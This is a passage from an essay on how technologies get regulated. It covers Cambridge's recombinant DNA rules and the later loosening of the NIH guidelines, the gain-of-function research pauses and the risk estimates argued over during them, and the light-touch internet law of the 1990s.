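The council also asked a board of residents to investigate. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people. They set out to require proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the work was safe for the city, a standard that nobody could have met in 1976. In January 1977 they in effect accepted containment instead of proof, unanimously approving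 the research on condition that scientists follow the NIH guidelines and a few extra rules.

The Cambridge city council passed *Ordinance No. 874* by 9 votes to 0 in February 1977. It required institutions to try to check whether engineered bacteria were living in their workers' intestines, and it banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories. The rules were easier to tighten than to loosen, because the ordinance automatically adopted later NIH amendments, but a city committee still had to review and approve any experiment that the NIH moved to a lower containment level than it had set in 1976.

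### The evidence for relaxing

The *E. coli* strain K-12 came from a patient in 1922, and after decades in laboratories it had lost much of its ability to live in people. When British researchers had volunteers swallow it in the mid-1970s, it disappeared from their intestines within days. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that nobody could turn it into a pathogen by inserting foreign DNA, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Bernard Talbot (1983).

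Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH directly tested the second danger in the 1974 letter. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very small doses and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. With Mark Israel, Hardy Chan and others, they put the whole polyoma genome into a plasmid in a crippled K-12 strain. If K-12 could carry a dangerous virus into an animal, mice given this strain should have become infected. They gave mice large doses of the live bacteria, by mouth or by injection, and looked for signs of infection such as antibodies to the virus.

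None of the mice that received these bacteria became infected. The inserted DNA was still infectious, since mice became infected when the team cut it out of the plasmid and injected it. The bacteria had evidently kept the viral DNA from reaching the animals' cells in a usable form.

The team got a different result with another carrier, a virus that infects bacteria. A single copy of the polyoma genome in this carrier did not infect mice. Two copies joined end to end sometimes infected mice when injected, because a mouse cell could cut a complete circular genome out of the pair, but they were still far less infectious than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later in 1979 that people were reading these results too favourably. The experiments also showed little about the danger from bacteria that made a toxin or a hormone.

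High doses matter in such a test because a few dozen mice would probably not reveal a rare event. Suppose that 100 mice each receive a million times the dose a worker might swallow in an accident, and none becomes infected. We can then be 95% confident that the infection rate at that dose is below about 3%. If risk is proportional to dose, the risk from the accident is below about three in 100 million. If the mice had received only the accidental dose, the same result would show only that the risk was below about 3%. Risk may not be proportional to dose, but assuming that it is will more likely overstate the danger from a few bacteria than understate it.

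The polyoma results appeared in *Science* in March 1979, three months after the NIH first relaxed its guidelines. Officials had therefore begun loosening the rules because of the Falmouth consensus and several years of uneventful work, and the mouse experiments mainly supported the larger changes that followed. The rules also delayed the experiments, because the NIH required P4 containment for them and the team had to wait for one of the country's few P4 laboratories to be ready.

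### How far the rules loosened

The changes came quickly, as Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, shows.

| Date | Main change to the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and no rules for those thought least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, which most researchers now had to report only to a local committee |
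| November 1980 | Lower containment for work in other host organisms, and fewer notifications |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

Five years after the first guidelines, somewhat less than 80% of recombinant DNA research became exempt. About 80% of studies used K-12, but the exemption left out some K-12 work, such as growing very large cultures and cloning genes for potent toxins.

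In April 1981 the advisory committee discussed a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, to go further and make the guidelines voluntary. A working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them compulsory. The NIH still requires institutions it funds to follow the guidelines, which now cover synthetic DNA as well.

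The recombinant DNA record shows that strict early rules do not always last, but Cambridge's rules outlasted the federal ones. In April 1981, three months before the K-12 exemption, the city applied its own rules to commercial laboratories and made companies share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Other towns copied Cambridge, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own.

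The companies wanted the city to keep its rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) reports that Cambridge accidentally left them out of its published bylaws in the late 1970s, so they lapsed. Officials at Biogen, a young biotechnology company, asked the city to restore them. A company needed a loan to build a factory, and lenders wanted assurance that neighbours would not shut it down. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The spill threatened the negotiations even though Biogen said the bacteria were harmless.

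Scheffler argues that local rules helped Boston become the world's densest centre of biotechnology by making investment predictable. The rules clearly did not prevent the industry's growth, but Boston also had Harvard and MIT, whose professors helped found some of the companies. California built a large industry too, although some companies there at first looked for towns without such rules. The local history is better evidence that companies will defend rules they have adapted to than that those rules caused the industry to grow.

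### Why the NIH could change its rules

In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do recombinant DNA work (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Their small number made it possible for a voluntary moratorium to hold, but it does less to explain why the rules were later relaxed, because by the early 1980s thousands of laboratories were using the technique and the rules still loosened.

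Who wrote the rules mattered more. The NIH guidelines were conditions on research funding, and the agency could change these conditions without Congress or a court. Other federal funders adopted the guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily. The first revision was still slow because the 1976 text had no amendment procedure. The advisory committee started drafting in spring 1977, and the NIH finished in December 1978, after mailing a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and holding a public hearing.

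The 1978 version fixed this by letting anyone propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and one official made the final decision. After that, the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. In practice this was planned review, but new evidence or a request could start it at any time.

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, some proposing federal licences or a total moratorium, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had become law, the 1981 exemption might have needed another act of Congress. That can take decades. Congress did not fix the main defects of its 1976 chemicals law until 2016.

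Recombinant DNA was also easier to test than nanomaterials. Researchers could feed bacteria to mice or volunteers and get an answer in weeks or months, and a result for K-12 applied to most of the field. A result for one shape or size of nanomaterial might not hold for another.

The rules may also have been relaxed because people who would benefit from looser rules helped to write them. All 14 original members of the advisory committee were scientists, including Rowe. The committee added two lay members in 1976, and the NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members after the 1978 revision, at least six with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. By then bacteria were producing human insulin and growth hormone, so companies and patients also wanted the work to go ahead. The Reagan administration favoured lighter regulation in general. The evidence on K-12 was good enough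 to justify the exemption, but it might have changed the rules much more slowly if the scientists on the committee had had nothing to gain.

### What the caution cost

Cernea Clark reports that in 2025, at the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of it. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape outside control.

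Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a remarkable success but think the fears were greatly overstated. Both can be right, because nobody in 1974 had the evidence available in 1981. By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. Containment may explain some of that safety, but it can't explain the years since 1981, when scientists have done most K-12 work under ordinary laboratory practice.

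James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but had turned against restrictions by the time of the conference. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that he heckled the other participants, saying they could not even measure the risks. He was right, and precaution is supposed to apply when risks cannot be measured, but Watson wanted everyone to get on with their experiments.

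The precautions heavily restricted a few kinds of research. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, but scientists who wanted to clone human genes or animal viruses faced severe limits for more than four years. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. Cambridge had banned all such work, so the team flew to a military research centre at Porton Down in England. Contamination ruined the experiment, and the team brought home a rat gene. That month the company Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria, using a gene that chemists had built from scratch and that didn't need P4 conditions. Patients therefore lost little time in this case, but scientists who wanted to study natural human genes couldn't avoid the limits by using a synthetic gene.

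Paul Berg may have had second thoughts about raising the alarm. When an interviewer asked whether he regretted it, he grinned slightly and declined to answer, according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute.

The delay looks reasonable if the early fears were credible, since it was short, it covered few laboratories and the NIH ended it as the evidence came in. The critics have a stronger case when they ask why the evidence took so long. Researchers could have tested whether K-12 could live in a human intestine without cloning anything, and the NIH could have built a P4 laboratory for the polyoma experiment years earlier. The 1974 letter had called for a programme of experiments on the hazards, but the NIH did not issue a formal plan for assessing risks until 1979, after it had begun to relax the guidelines.

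### What the scientists left out

The third account concerns the questions the meeting never took up. The organisers limited it to accidents, meaning the escape of dangerous organisms from a laboratory, and excluded deliberate misuse. Cobb, a biologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, thinks they assumed that the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with weapons. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a huge secret weapons programme, and he says members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. In June 1982 the NIH committee relied on the same treaty when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines.

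Participants said little about money either. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on a basic technique of genetic engineering. The inventors were Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, people would have seen the scientists' restraint as a way to get rich.

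The scientists also had a political reason to restrain themselves, since they feared that the federal government would impose harsher rules. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes them as performing responsibility in front of witnesses before anyone could impose it on them. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' freedom for a while but eventually makes the public distrust them. The political scientist Shobita Parthasarathy argues that a more global meeting would have earned more trust, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*.

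The Cambridge case partly tests this criticism, because the people who decided there had no stake in the research. They raised questions about workers' health and the city's sewers that the scientists had neglected. But they recommended rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's, and set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as beyond their task. A wider meeting at Asilomar might therefore have better protected workers and neighbours without producing very different limits on experiments.

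A broader agenda would also have been harder to finish. The 1975 meeting had a single question that participants could settle by voting, whereas the 300 people who met at Asilomar in February 2025 discussed topics from weapons to Indigenous knowledge and produced 27 statements. The narrow scope helped the scientists write workable rules quickly, but the rules covered only the danger they had chosen to discuss. No level of containment would have stopped a government that wanted to build a weapon in secret.

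## Whether a pause produces the missing evidence, judged by gain-of-function research

Supporters of precaution say that a pause gives scientists time to find out how dangerous an activity is. The 1974 moratorium seemed to support this, since within a few years biologists had good evidence that the bacterium they usually used was safe. Gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease, is a harder case for them. Scientists have paused some of this work three times since 2012, twice because the American government suspended funding, but experts have still disagreed by a factor of millions about how likely an accident is.

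### From the ferret experiments to the funding pause

In 2011 two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. The NIH funded both, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether it could evolve to spread that way. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might recreate it from the published papers.

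In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. During that year the board changed its mind, the journals published both papers, and officials in several countries reviewed their safety rules, but nobody measured the chance of an accident. In August 2013, seven months after the moratorium ended, 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar work on H7N9, another bird flu. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, found no international rules for deciding whether such projects should go ahead.

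Then American government laboratories had a run of accidents. In 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled live anthrax that they believed was dead, and sent out a mild flu virus without knowing that it contained H5N1. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy. The NIH identified 18 of its projects that the pause might cover. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wrote in *Scientific American* that scientists had begun discussing these risks a decade earlier, but that the discussion had stalled while the experiments went on. He thought the pause was a chance to finish that discussion.

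### Two estimates of the same danger

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) had already estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, using reports of accidents with dangerous pathogens in American laboratories. Staff in laboratories at the second-highest safety level had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak of a transmissible flu at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

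They then assumed that the pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which comes to between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, because only a toll of nearly 20 million fits the rest of the calculation. The expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

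A month later Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), used the same accident reports and got a very different answer. He calculated that an infection at his own laboratory, where ten people had access, would spread to someone outside less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such event killed 1.4 billion people, which he thought unrealistic, the expected toll would be about 0.04 deaths a year.

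The critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, answered in the same journal with *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). The table lists Fouchier's adjustments alongside their objections.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Reply from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four infections was viral, and only ten people have access | 14 | The record is too short to show that viral infections are rare |
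| His laboratory has stricter precautions than most | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | The accident record already includes vaccinated staff |
| Exposed staff take antiviral drugs | 5 | The record already includes treated staff too |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | The true factor is probably 5 to 8 |
| Exposed staff go into quarantine | 100 | The figure is arbitrary, and quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure |
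| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could happen in people |

Together these adjustments make the chance of an outbreak about 40 million times smaller than in the first estimate. A regulator in 2015 therefore had estimates of yearly deaths from one laboratory ranging from a small fraction of one to more than a million. No estimate of the benefits could have justified the same decision across that range.

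Fouchier was right that his laboratory was safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should allow for that. But the first step of his argument is too strong. If laboratories have recorded no viral infections in 2,044 years of work, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% a year (3 divided by 2,044, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence), which is close to the 0.2% he wanted to reduce.

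A more serious flaw in his method is that he multiplies the safeguards as if each worked independently, when drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose that nobody notices one infection in 20, and that 5% of those start an outbreak, the lowest chance in the first estimate. Then 0.25% of all infections would start an outbreak, a thousand times Fouchier's lowest figure, even if the safeguards prevented every outbreak from the other 19 in 20. Precautions inside a laboratory also don't help when staff unknowingly send live material out of it, as they did at the CDC.

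When experts estimate a very small risk, the chance that they have made a mistake can be much larger than the risk they calculate. The legal scholar Eric Johnson discusses this problem in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), mainly in connection with particle colliders. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that Fouchier was badly wrong and the correct figure was 0.01% a year, the overall risk would be about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate. Johnson therefore thinks courts should look beyond the numbers and ask whether the experts have a stake in the result or rely on untested assumptions. Fouchier did the research and declared a related patent. His critics had no such stake, but Lipsitch had publicly opposed the experiments before he estimated their risk.

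Fouchier had once called his ferret-transmissible virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now argued that it would spread poorly between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that if so, the experiments would be much less useful. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people, they argued, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high. But health officials who used the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about would be wrong three times out of four.

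More research could help to answer this question. During the pause, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015) compared 240 estimates of flu transmission in ferrets and people. Differences in how well types of flu spread among ferrets explained about two-thirds of the differences among people, although the studies used too few animals to classify a new virus with confidence. The result weakens Fouchier's reassurance but supports his experiments, since a virus that spreads well in ferrets is more likely to be both dangerous and worth knowing about. The team used existing studies, so it could have done the work without a pause.

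### What the commissioned study could not measure

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, to assess the risks and benefits, and asked it for the absolute risk of an accident. Its report came out in April 2016. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who both worked on it, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that they had to settle for relative risk, which meant they could say which experiments were riskier than others but not how risky any of them was.

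The main gap was in data on human error. The team found only one set of measurements from biological workplaces, a study of veterinary technicians bitten by animals, so it borrowed error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also had no complete record of laboratory accidents, and nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories it had. Other people still took absolute figures from the report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* puts the yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%, a 50-fold range.

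The study did find that people are a bigger danger than equipment. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the fan was to fail. This supports Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument that good equipment can't protect against mistakes people don't notice.

The pause did little to fill the gaps because stopping the experiments did not measure how often people make mistakes. While the work continued, officials could have collected that information from any laboratory that handles dangerous germs. Ritterson and Casagrande thought $5 million a year, about 0.1% of the budget of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, would do much to fill the gaps. They pointed to aviation as a model. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people, weeks after a crew from another airline had nearly crashed for the same reason. The government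 then set up a system for reporting near misses without blame. The accident rate has since fallen by about two-thirds, though better aircraft must account for some of the decline.

In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended a similar system for laboratories, but the White House left it out of its guidance the following January. In August 2026 the NIH proposed something like it. Institutions with NIH funding would have to report every incident at the two highest safety levels, including possible exposures (NIH summary, 2026). The draft would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines and cover natural pathogens as well as engineered ones (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). If the government had started such a system in 2014, it would now have more than a decade of records.

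### Four projects in seven years

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 because it had written a review procedure, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Under the procedure, the NIH and other agencies had to refer a proposal to the health department if they reasonably expected it to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Reviewers then weighed the risks and benefits before the agency could fund the work.

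Reviewers assessed four projects under the framework in about seven years, according to *Research Reviews*, a web page from ASPR, the office that oversaw the process. Two were flu projects that the pause had interrupted. Reviewers approved them in 2018 with changes to reduce the risk, and found that no safer method could answer the same questions. They rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two, in 2019 and 2024. Reviewers therefore did not approve projects automatically, but four cases are too few to show much about how well they judged risk.

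It is also hard to know whether four was the right number. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, criticised the process because officials had no written standard for when they should "reasonably" expect a dangerous result, so agencies might disagree about which projects to refer. The GAO recommended writing one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The health department had not done so by December 2025.

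The wording mattered for a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American charity that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the grant's experiments on bat coronaviruses fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. One altered virus then made mice sicker than the original had. In 2021 the NIH said that the charity should have reported this immediately, and that the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it. People can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the work was gain-of-function research, because they define the term differently.

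### What the rules forbid in late 2026

"Gain of function" can mean almost any change that gives an organism a new ability, including changes that make a flu virus grow better for a vaccine. Officials have tried to define the dangerous part by listing viruses, listing kinds of experiment and asking how bad the results could be. A list is clear but misses any pathogen nobody thought to include. Judging research by its possible consequences avoids that gap, but the researcher then has to predict the result of an experiment nobody has done.

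In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the 2017 review with older rules on research that others could misuse. It covered more pathogens and made scientists responsible for identifying risky work at the start. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The NIH suspended projects that June. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

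The new policy bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven results, if the consequences for society could be seriously bad. The results include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The policy covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must first confirm that it isn't banned research. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned research can lose federal funding for up to five years.

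The line between the two categories is vague. The policy bans research if the risk is "substantial" and requires review if experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial" likelihood, but it gives no number for either. According to a footnote, officials should weigh the benefits for medicines and vaccines against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. The policy also gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 days in another to write their guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review body is working. Unlike the 2014 pause, it came with no order for a new study of accident risk.

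In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director welcomed the first explicit ban on such research. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, Lipsitch, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, the Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

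### Halted vaccine and surveillance work

Many researchers say the pauses stopped work that protects people. In 2014 they complained about the effect on flu surveillance, vaccines and the search for laboratory animals that could catch MERS. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the pause did not apply to surveillance or vaccine programmes, or to tests on natural viruses unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous. They were right about the pause's wording, but the NIH's first list of affected projects was broader than necessary. The number of affected projects rose to 21, and the agency later allowed ten to continue, five on flu and five on MERS.

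The 2025 suspension seems to have reached further. Huxiu reports that it halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Tuberculosis researchers often study how the bacterium becomes resistant to drugs, and resistance is one of the seven listed results. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead. Officials reply that the policy still allows work on essential medical products, but a tuberculosis scientist whose grant has stopped may have to wait months to learn whether her work qualifies.

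People also disagree about how useful the riskiest experiments have been. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that the ferret studies had identified. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. The 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials who relied on that mutation could have overlooked the virus. The GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts disagreed on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

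Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the benefit of a gain-of-function experiment is only what it adds beyond the best alternative, because a government that stops funding these experiments can spend the money on other flu research. This argument is strong against the ferret studies, which competed with many safer projects for the same money, but much weaker against the tuberculosis grants, where the risk of a pandemic was small to begin with.

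### Research that American funding does not reach

Both the 2014 pause and the 2026 ban are conditions on federal money. The government could only ask privately funded scientists to join the pause, and according to the new policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such work. Institutions that receive federal money must now report risky projects that others pay for, but the ban doesn't stop those projects.

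Other countries can also continue the research during a pause. As of 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). Fouchier's team had European funding as well as American. A government that pays for part of a foreign project can demand safety measures, as American reviewers did when they approved the two flu projects. If it withdraws the money, it loses that influence, and the work may continue under weaker rules. But some foreign laboratories might not be able to afford the work without American support. The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any life sciences research in countries that officials judge to be a threat.

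The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how much these gaps matter. Some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect a laboratory accident in Wuhan, while many virologists think the virus came from animals at a market. In 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said that most available evidence pointed to animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared data the group had requested. Even proof of an accident would not show that gain-of-function research was to blame, since a worker could have caught a natural virus that the laboratory had collected.

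If investigators proved that an accident had started the pandemic, they would have a real case to compare with estimates of how often such an accident would happen, which range from once in a thousand years to once in 33 billion years. That case would matter more to the argument than anything the 2014 pause produced. But the records that might settle the question are in China, and American officials can't obtain them by suspending experiments at home.

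## Whether a permissive start can be tightened later, judged by early internet law

American officials restricted gain-of-function research while experts were still arguing about how dangerous it was, but they took the opposite approach to the internet. Between 1996 and 1998, Congress, the Supreme Court and the White House each decided to leave online companies mostly free of regulation, when only about 40 million people used the internet and Facebook did not yet exist. The thirty years of internet law since then can be used to test two arguments for light regulation, that it lets a technology grow and that governments can fix the harms once people see them.

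### What lawmakers expected of the internet

Congress wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) to undo a 1995 decision by a New York judge, who held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post accusing a stockbroking firm of fraud. The judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it deleted some offensive posts. An earlier judge had cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not check what it carried. A company could therefore protect itself by never removing anything. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes this as a perverse incentive in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

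Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what another person posted. Someone libelled in a letter can sue a newspaper that prints it, but can sue only the writer if the letter appears on a website. Congress left some other laws untouched, including federal criminal law and copyright.

Judges then read the protection broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted ads on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. He received death threats and asked AOL to remove the posts. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL, even though it had known about the posts. Section 230 removed many of the lawsuits that writers who favor permissive rules rely on. The early internet had little advance regulation and little liability for what users posted.

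The same act made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. In Reno v. ACLU (1997) the Supreme Court struck this down. According to Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, Justice John Paul Stevens found the law too vague and thought the government could have protected children in less restrictive ways. He also put the burden of proof on the government, writing that free expression outweighed any "theoretical but unproven benefit of censorship". Section 230 survived because nobody had challenged it.

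Five days later the Clinton administration published its framework for electronic commerce. The private sector was to lead, and President Clinton told federal agencies to encourage self-regulation, according to govinfo's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997). Al Gore had said in December 1992 that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and hand them to industry later. Simon, in an essay for the *Wilson Quarterly*, calls the change "an extraordinary turnabout". Ira Magaziner, who ran the project, described the new policy as a commitment by government not to act, according to the law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997).

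In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It also passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects a host from copyright suits if it removes infringing files when the owner complains. The European Union adopted a similar rule for all illegal content in its 2000 e-commerce directive. The directive also barred member states from requiring companies to get permission before opening an online service and from making hosts monitor everything they stored.

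| Decision | What its makers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Companies would remove offensive posts once doing so no longer got them sued, and parents would filter the rest | Large platforms did moderate, but they also came to choose which posts each user sees |
| Reno v. ACLU (1997) | People would seldom meet indecent material by accident, and good parental software would soon be common | Feeds show people material they never searched for, and many parents don't use the controls |
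| Clinton framework (1997) | Companies would protect privacy without being told to | In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that only 20% of a random sample of sites followed its four basic privacy principles even in part |
| Tax law (1998) | A young industry needed a short break from new taxes | Congress kept extending the break and made it permanent in 2016 |
| Copyright law (1998) | Copyright owners would find the copies and hosts would take them down | Owners send far more complaints than staff could read one by one |
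| EU directive (2000) | Hosts would passively store other people's files | The most popular hosts rank and recommend what they store |

Most of these expectations suited an internet where people looked for things themselves. They were reasonable in the 1990s but wrong about the software that decides what to show people next, which now causes the most trouble. Early regulators would probably have missed it too, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. A strict law in 1996 would most likely have targeted pornography.

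### Whether light rules caused the growth

The American legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that law made Silicon Valley. Europe and Asia also had skilled programmers, but their rules on privacy, copyright and liability were stricter. The timing is consistent with his argument, but also with other explanations. The American government had paid for the internet's early development, and American companies had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. Local phone calls often carried no extra charge, so people could stay online for hours. Section 230 applied to the whole country at once, so there was no state without it to use as a comparison.

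Copyright offers a rough comparison, because Section 230 does not cover it. A host that ignored a copyright complaint could lose its protection from liability, whereas Section 230 still protected a host that ignored a libel complaint. YouTube, whose users upload music and film, became the world's largest video site under the stricter rule, although it spent seven years fighting a billion-dollar suit from the media company Viacom. A duty to act on complaints evidently did not prevent growth, though it may have slowed it.

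Economists have better evidence on later changes in the rules. Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School studied a 2008 ruling that let the cable company Cablevision store customers' recordings on its own servers. The ruling reassured investors in cloud computing, where companies also store customers' files on their own servers. Lerner compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling, and estimated that it led to an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of investment in the American companies over two and a half years.

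The method assumes that without the ruling, investment would have changed by the same amount in America and Europe. Suppose American investment rises from 100 to 150 and European investment from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the ruling is then 40. But if something else reduced European investment by 15 more than American investment, the true effect is only 25. The financial crisis is an obvious candidate for such a distortion in Lerner's comparison, since the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling and the crisis hit the two economies differently. Amazon had also begun selling cloud services two years before the ruling, so American companies might have pulled ahead anyway.

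Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) had a stronger design. They used surveys of 3.3 million people about 9,596 advertising campaigns to study the European privacy directive of 2002, which limited how advertisers could track people online. In each campaign, a random selection of a website's visitors saw the advertisement and the rest did not. The difference between the two groups in how many people intended to buy the product measures the advertisement's effect. After European countries put the directive into law, that effect shrank by about 65% compared with countries outside Europe.

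The law probably caused the change, rather than Europeans growing tired of advertisements, because Europeans responded as before to advertisements on foreign sites, while foreigners responded less to those on European sites. The study measures stated intentions instead of sales, and it doesn't estimate the value of the privacy people gained. It is good evidence that tracking rules hurt advertisers, who paid for most of the free internet.

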